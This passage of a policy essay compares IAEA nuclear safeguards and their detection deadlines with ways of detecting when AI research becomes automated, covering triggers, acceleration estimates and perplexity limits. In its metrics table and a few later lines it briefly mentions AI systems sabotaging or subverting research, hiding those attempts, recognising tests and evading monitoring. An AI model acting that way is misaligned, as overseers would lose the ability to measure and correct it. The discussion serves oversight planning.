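More frequent accounting should help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between checks. At the same 1% error, a weekly balance at Rokkasho could reveal a loss of about 5 kg. But a full stocktake takes about a week, so the plant would have to measure material while it was moving through the equipment, which is less accurate. Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley of the Los Alamos laboratory were hopeful in *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants* that such measurements,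 combined with ordinary accounting, might meet the IAEA's goals. Kuperman and colleagues report that one such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6%. They add that Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, acknowledged in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting the loss of a single significant quantity.

Other plants have had similar trouble:

- **Tokai fuel plant, Japan.** By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was missing from the accounts, and the operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring it there had an error of about 15%, or more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until an American campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and took until November 1996 to reduce the discrepancy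 to less than 10 kg.
- **Thorp reprocessing plant, United Kingdom.** A pipe leaked for about eight months before the plant's accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, and finding the leak took another month. By then the spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody had stolen it, but the European inspectorate responsible for the plant had the same one-month goal as the IAEA and apparently did not notice the loss either.

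Kuperman and colleagues stress that Japan was cooperating with the IAEA and used some of the most advanced safeguards in the world. A state that wanted to hide a diversion could make the accounts even less reliable.

Islam, Johnson and Sellinschegg explain in *Meeting Timeliness Requirements in Reprocessing Plants* that inspectors can check a reprocessing plant's spent fuel pond and its store of finished plutonium with fairly simple methods, but the material being processed in between is harder to check. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, but in 1983 it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much they added to the chance of detection.

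Measures of research automation could have the same weakness. If a company's estimate of how much research its AI systems do is uncertain by ten percentage points, a rise of five points in a month could easily go unnoticed.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Better measurements at declared plants would not have revealed most of Iraq's weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, these were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and they occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

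Iraq was enriching uranium and developing weapons elsewhere. Even after the war, its April 1991 declaration omitted enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and weapons facilities at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa, according to an IAEA account on the Federation of American Scientists website. A witness quoted in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* said the agency had consistently rated Iraq's cooperation "exemplary", and that this was accurate for the places it inspected.

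The timeliness goals could not help at the secret sites, because the deadline for detection ran from when a state diverted declared material. An undeclared programme could use uranium that the state had never declared. Other governments had suspected that Iraq had a weapons programme, but *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards* concludes that they had grossly underestimated it.

Iraq also planned the kind of sudden diversion that the goals were meant to catch. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it intended to make a single bomb from highly enriched uranium that was under safeguards. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an American intelligence estimate that this would take six months to a year. With two inspections a year, a diversion just after a visit could have gone unnoticed for about six months, so in the worst case inspectors would have discovered it only as Iraq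 finished the bomb.

A deadline for detecting the automation of AI research would have a similar gap if it covered only projects that companies declared. A company could meet every reporting requirement for its main laboratory while automating research in another division or country.

### How often inspectors met the goals

The IAEA reports on its performance in an annual *Safeguards Implementation Report*, which it gives to governments but does not publish in full. In 1989 a British member of parliament asked how often the agency had missed its goals the year before, and the minister replied that the report was confidential (Hansard, 1989).

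Some figures later became public. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, reproduced extracts from three of the reports in *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute. This table shows how many plants fully met each component of the inspection goal in 2000.

| Type of plant | Number of plants | Quantity component fully met | Timeliness component fully met |
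|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 182 | 86% | 85% |
| Reprocessing | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Enrichment | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 38 | 90% | 100% |
| Other | 119 | 92% | 88% |

Among plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including material in spent fuel, 85% fully met the timeliness component and 7% partly met it. For a plant to partly meet it, inspectors had to complete the required checks in more than 70% of the periods when a significant quantity was present, so they could miss three in a year at a plant with monthly checks.

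These percentages measure how much of its planned inspection work the agency completed, not how often it would have caught a diversion. For example, three of the four reprocessing plants fully met both components in 2000, despite the limits of accounting at such plants. A missed goal was also not evidence that anyone had taken material.

The agency gave more weight to the quantity component because it mattered more to the yearly conclusion about whether a state had diverted any material. For example, if inspectors miss two monthly visits to a store and then find everything in place, they can be fairly confident that nothing was diverted, although any warning of a diversion would have come too late.

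The agency published less detail about its performance after 2000. For 2010, it combined quantity and timeliness into a single figure for each type of plant. In the largest group of states, which had the broader conclusion and therefore reduced inspections, 93% of the power reactors evaluated met their objectives, but only 74% of the conversion and fuel fabrication plants did. The 2015 tables contain no attainment figures. Heinonen attributes part of the change to the move away from uniform inspection criteria, but argues that governments can no longer see how well the agency's inspections support its conclusions.

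Lack of money constrained the IAEA throughout. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency cannot afford to meet the timeliness goals everywhere, and that many of the plants the goals cover pose very little risk. He also finds little evidence that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time.

### What defenders of the system reply

One reply to Cochran is that the goals were never meant to meet his standard. Bragin, of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, points out that nobody intended inspectors to apply the provisional goals mechanically. The goals were also expensive to meet. In 1997, inspections between yearly stocktakes cost two and a half times as much as the stocktakes. This is a good reason not to treat every missed visit as a failure, but it does not give governments any more time to respond.

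The argument from deterrence is stronger. A government may decide against diversion if it expects to be caught eventually, even if it could finish a bomb first. The IAEA argued in 1983 that a state would gain little from a sudden diversion, because it would know that inspectors would discover the loss by the next stocktake. Deterrence does not require certain detection, but the agency admitted that it could not know how a state judged the risk, or what penalties other governments would impose.

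By 1983 the agency had found no diversion in 20 years of inspections, which fits this argument but has another possible explanation. Inspections may have deterred states from using declared material, or states that wanted a bomb may have preferred secret sites, as Iraq did. Even a preference for secret sites is somewhat useful, because a secret programme takes time and money to build and gives intelligence agencies something to find.

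Other defenders put less weight on speed. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described wide disagreement about how timely safeguards needed to be, and about whether the agency should prioritize detecting losses faster or detecting smaller ones. Many member states cared more about assurance that others were keeping their promises than about deterring diversion. On that view, an inspector is like a financial auditor, who confirms after the event that the accounts are correct.

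Jennekens, who was then in charge of IAEA safeguards, had argued in the IAEA's *Bulletin* a year earlier that checks rigorous enough to provide assurance would also deter diversion, so the agency did not need to choose between the two aims. A yearly audit can reassure a state's neighbours and make them less likely to want weapons of their own, but it would not warn them in time if the state started diverting material the day after the auditors left.

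The state-level methods that the IAEA adopted after Iraq could use satellite images or other evidence to reveal a secret plant while a state is still building it. That could give governments months of extra warning, far more than they would gain from checking a plutonium store every week instead of every month.

The extra warning depends on finding the undeclared plant. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the additional protocol would not guarantee finding every undeclared activity. Kuperman and colleagues add that a state could send diverted material to another country for processing, and they object to reducing inspections at declared plants in the meantime. Larrimore writes that the new approach also did not settle how often the agency should search for undeclared work, or whether it had a legal basis for setting deadlines to find it.

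## What level of research automation should start the clock?

We don't know at what level research automation becomes dangerous, so any choice of starting event would be a judgement. The acceleration factor is the most relevant measure because the worry is about fast progress, but a company can measure it only after progress has sped up. Models' scores on research tasks give earlier warning but also more false alarms. A series of triggers is probably most workable, with early signs leading to closer measurement and later ones to disruptive action.

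### Why automation is harder to define than missing plutonium

Inspectors can look for missing plutonium by comparing a plant's stock with its records. The size of loss they look for, called the significant quantity, has a physical basis because a bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium.

Research has no such balance. Suppose 1,000 researchers work 40,000 hours a week, and AI agents start doing work that would take people another 40,000 hours each week. AI now does half of the research, but the researchers still work 40,000 hours and nothing is missing from the company's records. To measure the change, an auditor would have to estimate how long people would have taken to do the AI's work.

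Automation also increases gradually. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. An AI system leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. A regulator could therefore put the automated share of Anthropic's research at about a quarter or at more than 90%, depending on whether it counted only the work Claude led or all the work Claude contributed to.

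The law does not set a threshold for AI either. Diverting even a little declared plutonium is forbidden, so the significant quantity only has to guide inspections. Automating research is lawful, so a threshold for AI would have to separate ordinary automation from the kind that should worry a government. It might also give companies a reason to hide automation they now advertise. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate it for fear of government intervention.

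### What the available measures show, and how early

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. They describe many of these as lagging indicators, but describe AI scores on research tasks and trials that compare AI with people as leading indicators. In the table, a lagging metric is one that changes only after automation has happened. The feasibility ratings come from Chan and colleagues.

| Metric | Timing | Feasibility | Main weakness as a trigger |
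|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Leads | High | Tests only partly resemble real research |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Leads | Moderate | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage | Does not measure automation | Low to moderate | Shows only how well oversight works |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Does not measure automation | High | Models may recognise the tests |
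| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Lags | Moderate to high | Does not show what caused the gain |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Mostly lags | High | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Lags | Low to moderate | Staff may play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Lags | Moderate | Time also shifts when priorities change |
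| Defects in AI-generated work | Lags | Low to moderate | Companies may define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Lags | Low to moderate | AI systems may hide their attempts |
| Number and performance of researchers | Lags | Moderate to high | Staff numbers may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Division of computing power between activities | Lags | Moderate to high | Customer demand also changes the split |
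| Capital share of research spending | Lags | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | May lead slightly | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

A company can test a new model as soon as training ends, before the model has done any of the company's research. The "High" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework is a capability trigger of this kind. It applies to a model whose impact would match giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

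Most research tests cover software engineering. Real projects have vaguer goals, last longer and involve more coordination, so rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is. Tests also stop being informative once models reach the top score. Webull reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to reach this limit by August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues count research scores among the lagging measures.

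Comparative trials would reveal more. If AI working alone outperformed teams of people and AI, human help would no longer be improving results on those tasks. But such trials are expensive, and a company would have to repeat them with comparable people to see a trend.

Records of time, computing power and spending show what has changed inside a company. If researchers spend fewer hours writing code and more hours directing and reviewing AI, that is strong evidence of automation. A company may also be automating if the computing power it uses to run AI for its own staff rises relative to what it uses for customers. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from business growth.

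The capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 75%. If it adds a $4 billion training run, the share rises to 83%, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work would be a poor guide to speed. Imagine a project that people would finish in 100 days, and suppose AI does its part instantly:

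**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work automated)**

If AI does half the work of a 100-day project, the project takes 50 days. At 90% it takes ten days, and at 95% it takes five. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the speed-up only from 2 times to about 2.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20. Real speed-ups would be smaller, because AI takes time to work and experiments need chips. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about a single task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research. Such a task could hold back the whole process, and automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing metrics of automation.

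### Measuring the speed of progress

An acceleration factor avoids this problem by measuring the result of automation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold of this kind. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement.** Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
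- **Dramatic acceleration.** AI progress has sped up dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. Progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without that help and the fastest rate it has seen without it over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

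Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power improves by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would improve it by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so the company would need an 81-fold improvement in a single year to double the rate.

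This is a demanding test. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how much faster researchers' work would have to become. She assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast without extra computing power would then require speeding up researchers' work by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

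Her figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that a trigger set at doubled progress would start the clock late, because AI might have to make researchers several times as fast before overall progress doubled.

The condition about causes is needed because progress can speed up for reasons other than research automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. This speedup would nearly have set off a trigger based only on speed.

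Such a change can also raise the baseline. If a company counted the faster rate after April 2024 as progress without significant help from AI, progress would have to reach 3.8 times the earlier rate before the trigger went off. This choice would matter most if AI had already contributed to the faster rate, because the baseline would then include some of the acceleration the trigger is meant to detect. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 after readers said the wording could be clearer.

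The words "or expect" could gain a lot of time. Suppose progress doubles on 1 January. A company that finishes a new model every three months and needs three models to confirm the trend would not observe the doubling until the end of September. If it had good reason the previous October to expect the doubling, it could act almost a year sooner. The IAEA's 2022 definition of detection time gives inspectors a similar advantage, because they can look for a secret reprocessing plant before the state diverts any fuel.

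Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic's threshold does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how far ahead the company should look, so a company using the same wording could delay by saying it was not yet confident. People can also disagree about whether a company has already met the threshold. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

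### Measuring the model instead of the research

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that does not depend on who or what did the research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

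Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's scale GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models less than 0.8. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at roughly 0.68–0.7, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits, measured by perplexity and other means, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar call for agreed limits a week later, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

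Perplexity could provide an early trigger. A company can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the model has learned to carry out research tasks. The company doesn't have to work out how much progress came from AI. This also means perplexity cannot show whether research automation has happened, so the clock would start when a model reached a certain level of capability.

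Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. It leaves out what models learn after pretraining, companies could manipulate it, and it could push companies towards riskier methods.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for differences in capability that loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much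 of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Models may become much more capable without a change in perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about half as fast (range 35–75%) as among the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models.

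The greatest danger for a detection deadline is that research automation could arrive without any further fall in perplexity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this plausible. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that companies might turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. A trigger set below the current perplexity level would then never go off.

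Companies might also make the number worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick, but other tricks could be harder to recognise. Kaplan thinks a company could worsen its loss at almost no cost without making its model weaker.

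He worries that companies held back in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which is riskier because badly designed tasks can teach a model unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily create a shared set of texts.

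They still favour a limit, as one measure among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress, and quotes a METR commenter who thinks it is much better than measuring computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of chips would not show. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

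### Who can say how much is too much?

Bodkin and colleagues object that measuring automation is not enough to decide when to act. They find no answer to what value of Chan and colleagues' metrics would indicate excessive risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on AI's role in their research, but neither has said what values would trigger limits. Anthropic's doubling threshold is specific, but nobody has shown that risk becomes excessive at twice the normal rate rather than at one and a half or three times.

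Some researchers doubt that any number would make a good threshold. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent warned that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the risk of runaway progress.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing human understanding instead. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Those people would need to understand thoroughly how it is designed and how it works, but would not have to explain model behaviour that nobody in the field understands. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem.

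Such an audit would produce a clear event, and repeated failures could show that AI was doing research its supervisors no longer followed. But auditors would still have to judge how much understanding was enough. Researchers might understand every project while AI made the whole company move dangerously fast, so a comprehension audit could not replace a measure of speed.

The IAEA's significant quantities and detection times began as provisional guidelines, so a partial answer is that an AI threshold could begin the same way. A provisional threshold could let companies start measuring the same thing and expose problems with the definition.

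When the IAEA set its threshold, however, several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so experts knew roughly how much plutonium was enough. Nobody has seen research automation lead to catastrophic capabilities, so a threshold for AI would have a much weaker basis. It should also have a deadline for review, because provisional numbers can last for decades, as the IAEA's did.

### The cost of an early or late alarm

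An early trigger leaves more time to respond but goes off more often when no danger follows. The next table shows this trade-off with invented figures. In this example, dangerous capabilities arrive in month 24, and companies and governments need nine months to respond, so they must discover the change by month 15.

| Trigger | When it happens | When someone discovers it | Time left | False alarms out of ten |
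|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models reach expert scores on research tasks | Month 3 | Month 4 | 20 months | 8 |
| AI leads half of the company's research | Month 10 | Month 13 | 11 months | 5 |
| The company expects progress to double | Month 12 | Month 12 | 12 months | 4 |
| Measurements confirm that progress has doubled | Month 14 | Month 20 | 4 months | 2 |

Waiting for confirmed measurements gives the fewest false alarms, but the response would finish five months too late. Starting the clock based on test scores would leave 11 months to spare, but eight out of ten alarms would be false.

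Whether that matters depends on what the trigger requires. If a company only has to measure automation every month instead of every quarter, eight false alarms would do little harm. If it has to halt training for six months, few companies would accept a trigger that was usually wrong. High test scores could therefore lead to more frequent measurement, and an expected doubling could lead to a report to the government and preparations for stronger action. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

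Combining measures can also help. Suppose a company uses three independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 70% chance of revealing a real change in time. If any one can start the clock, the chance of revealing the change rises to 97%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27%. If two must agree, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% and the chance of revealing a real change is 78%, both better than with a single measure. The benefit would be smaller if all three relied on the same company records, because one mistake or deception could affect them all. Including a test that an outside organisation ran on the company's models would reduce that risk.

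## How long might it take to go from automated research to dangerous capabilities?

Estimates range from less than a year to never. The shortest assume that each speed-up in AI progress brings the next one sooner. Researchers who expect slower progress point to limits on computing power, ideas getting harder to find, and work that AI does not speed up. People also disagree about which capability should count as dangerous. A simple calculation with plausible figures gives about a year from when the pace of AI progress has doubled, but other plausible figures give anything from a few months to nearly three years.

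### Where the dangerous step ends

The IAEA's conversion time ends when a state has finished the metal components of a weapon, but for AI there are several possible end points. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Mowshowitz (2026) lists others in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and the American think tank IFP names particular harms.

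| End point | Meaning | Problem as an end point |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Not harmful in itself |
| AI that dominates top experts | AI is better than the best people at virtually all tasks | Serious harm could come earlier |
| Superintelligence | AI is much smarter than people in every way | Serious harm could come much earlier |
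| A named harmful capability | For example, AI could enable a major cyber or biological attack | May arrive without research automation |
| Point of no return | People's decisions can no longer change the outcome | Hard to recognise in time |

A named capability has the advantage that people can test for it. But IFP points out that models can already design working viral genomes and beat virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If the end point were a biological attack, there might be little time left even if companies automated their research slowly.

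A deadline based on the time to superintelligence would probably be too long, because AI could become dangerous long before it surpassed people at everything.

A superhuman AI researcher may be the closest match for the IAEA's end point, which is finished metal components. A state that has these components needs little more time to build a weapon. Mowshowitz similarly expects a company with a superhuman AI researcher to build much more capable systems quickly.

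### How doubled progress could mean tenfold faster research

Whatever the end point, the estimate depends on how fast AI is improving and how strongly AI itself drives the improvement. Cotra's calculation begins with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate. She uses this to infer how much faster the company's researchers must be working.

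If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the extra progress:

**algorithmic speed-up needed to double overall progress = 1 + 1 ÷ (algorithms' share of normal progress)**

If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, as in Anthropic's example, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra also suggests 2.5–3 times, but uses a range of 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

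Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra gives researchers' work and computing power equal weight, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of researchers' work. To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.

She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to make up for that by hiring people and buying chips. If hiring continues at its old rate, AI has to supply more and more work to keep progress at its new speed.

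Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one another.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such estimates can be badly wrong. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

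### Why this could lead to superintelligence within a year

Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the next step in Cotra's argument. It took about a year's worth of AI progress to go from a modest speed-up in that progress to a doubling of its pace. If another doubling needs the same amount of progress, it will take only six months, because progress is now twice as fast, and the one after that will take three months. The table continues the pattern.

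| Speed compared with the old rate | Time until speed doubles again | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 9 months |
| 8 times | 6 weeks | 10½ months |
| 16 times | 3 weeks | 11¼ months |

The total never exceeds 12 months, however many steps we add. Taken literally, this extrapolation means AI would become infinitely capable within a year. Cotra doesn't expect that, because software can't keep becoming more efficient forever, but she thinks the limit is very far away. She calls the extrapolation naive. According to Häggström, she still takes it seriously because a more realistic model could give either a longer or a shorter time.

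The result depends on each doubling needing the same amount of progress. Suppose instead that each needs twice as much as the last. The second doubling would then need two years' worth of progress at four times the old rate, which takes six months. The third would need four years' worth at eight times the old rate, which also takes six months. Progress would keep accelerating, but the doublings would no longer get shorter. If each doubling needed four times as much progress as the last, they would take six months, then a year, then two years.

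Häggström also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Shlegeris accepts much of the same reasoning, including a roughly tenfold speed-up in research, but thinks the naive result is less likely than not.

### What could slow progress down

**Computing power for experiments** may be the most important limit. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI would compress years of progress into months or less.

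A lot depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of a full training run. If training runs grow tenfold, so does each experiment, and the same chips can run only a tenth as many. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled how far research work can replace computing power. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues' summary of the limited data, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to training runs. If small experiments can show what will work in large models, computing power is much less of an obstacle.

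Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute grew no faster than before. This is some evidence against the strictest limit, under which extra research work could not help without faster growth in computing power. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace.

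AI may also have contributed less to the doubling than METR estimated. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below 50%.

Suppose AI accounts for exactly half of the increase, and would alone have raised overall progress to 1.5 times the old rate. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they would have to improve twice as fast, and researchers would have to work four times as fast instead of nine. Further acceleration would depend partly on getting more chips, which takes longer than copying software.

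**Harder ideas** slow progress because researchers make the easiest improvements first and then have to look for harder ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy improvements in AI: removing duplicate text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) thinks this effect is strong enough that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace of progress.

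**Work other than coding** could become a bottleneck. Suppose AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code but does not help them choose experiments, interpret results or agree on what to do next. If coding and other work matter equally and combine by the same square-root rule, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same job, useful code increases by a factor of about 4.4, and research output by about 2.1.

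Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to turn research work into software progress:

**software progress = (research work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45**

With the same computing power, 2.8 times as much research work makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. This speedup is below the lower end of Cotra's range. If her estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers with much more than coding.

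**Waiting time** is also hard to remove. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. This matters because, according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI capability can approach infinity by a particular date only if the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero. Cotra's third step takes six weeks, which is less than such a training run. Companies may be able to shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear by how much.

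A minimum time between generations would not prevent very fast progress. If a new generation arrived every three months and each brought a larger improvement than the last, capabilities could still advance faster than companies and governments could respond.

Dangerous cyber capabilities could arrive well before equally dangerous biological ones. AI can quickly check whether a computer program works, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

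### What the models estimate

In most models, the pace of progress depends on whether AI can improve itself fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. A common measure of this is the return to research effort, *r*. Suppose AI has fully automated research and the number of chips stays the same. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates because better software expands the automated workforce fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

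Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the simplest version of the model, with no duplicated work, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and about 28% less if *r* is 1.9.

The table compares the main estimates. They start from different levels of automation and measure different things.

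| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year | Each doubling of speed needs the same amount of progress |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028 | Recent trends continue and nobody deliberately slows down |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation | *r* stays at 1.2–1.9 and no other bottleneck appears |
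| Tadepalli | Self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations | Computing power for experiments and training is not a limit |
| Naam | The feedback loop is 5–10 times too weak to sustain itself | Based on data available in September 2026, before METR's report |

Tadepalli's result is close to even because his model requires AI both to learn more kinds of research and to do more research with each chip. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, a company has to spread the same chips over more work.

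He measures each condition as a return that must be above 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for learning new tasks (95% range 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45–2.52). Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, which explains much of the uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

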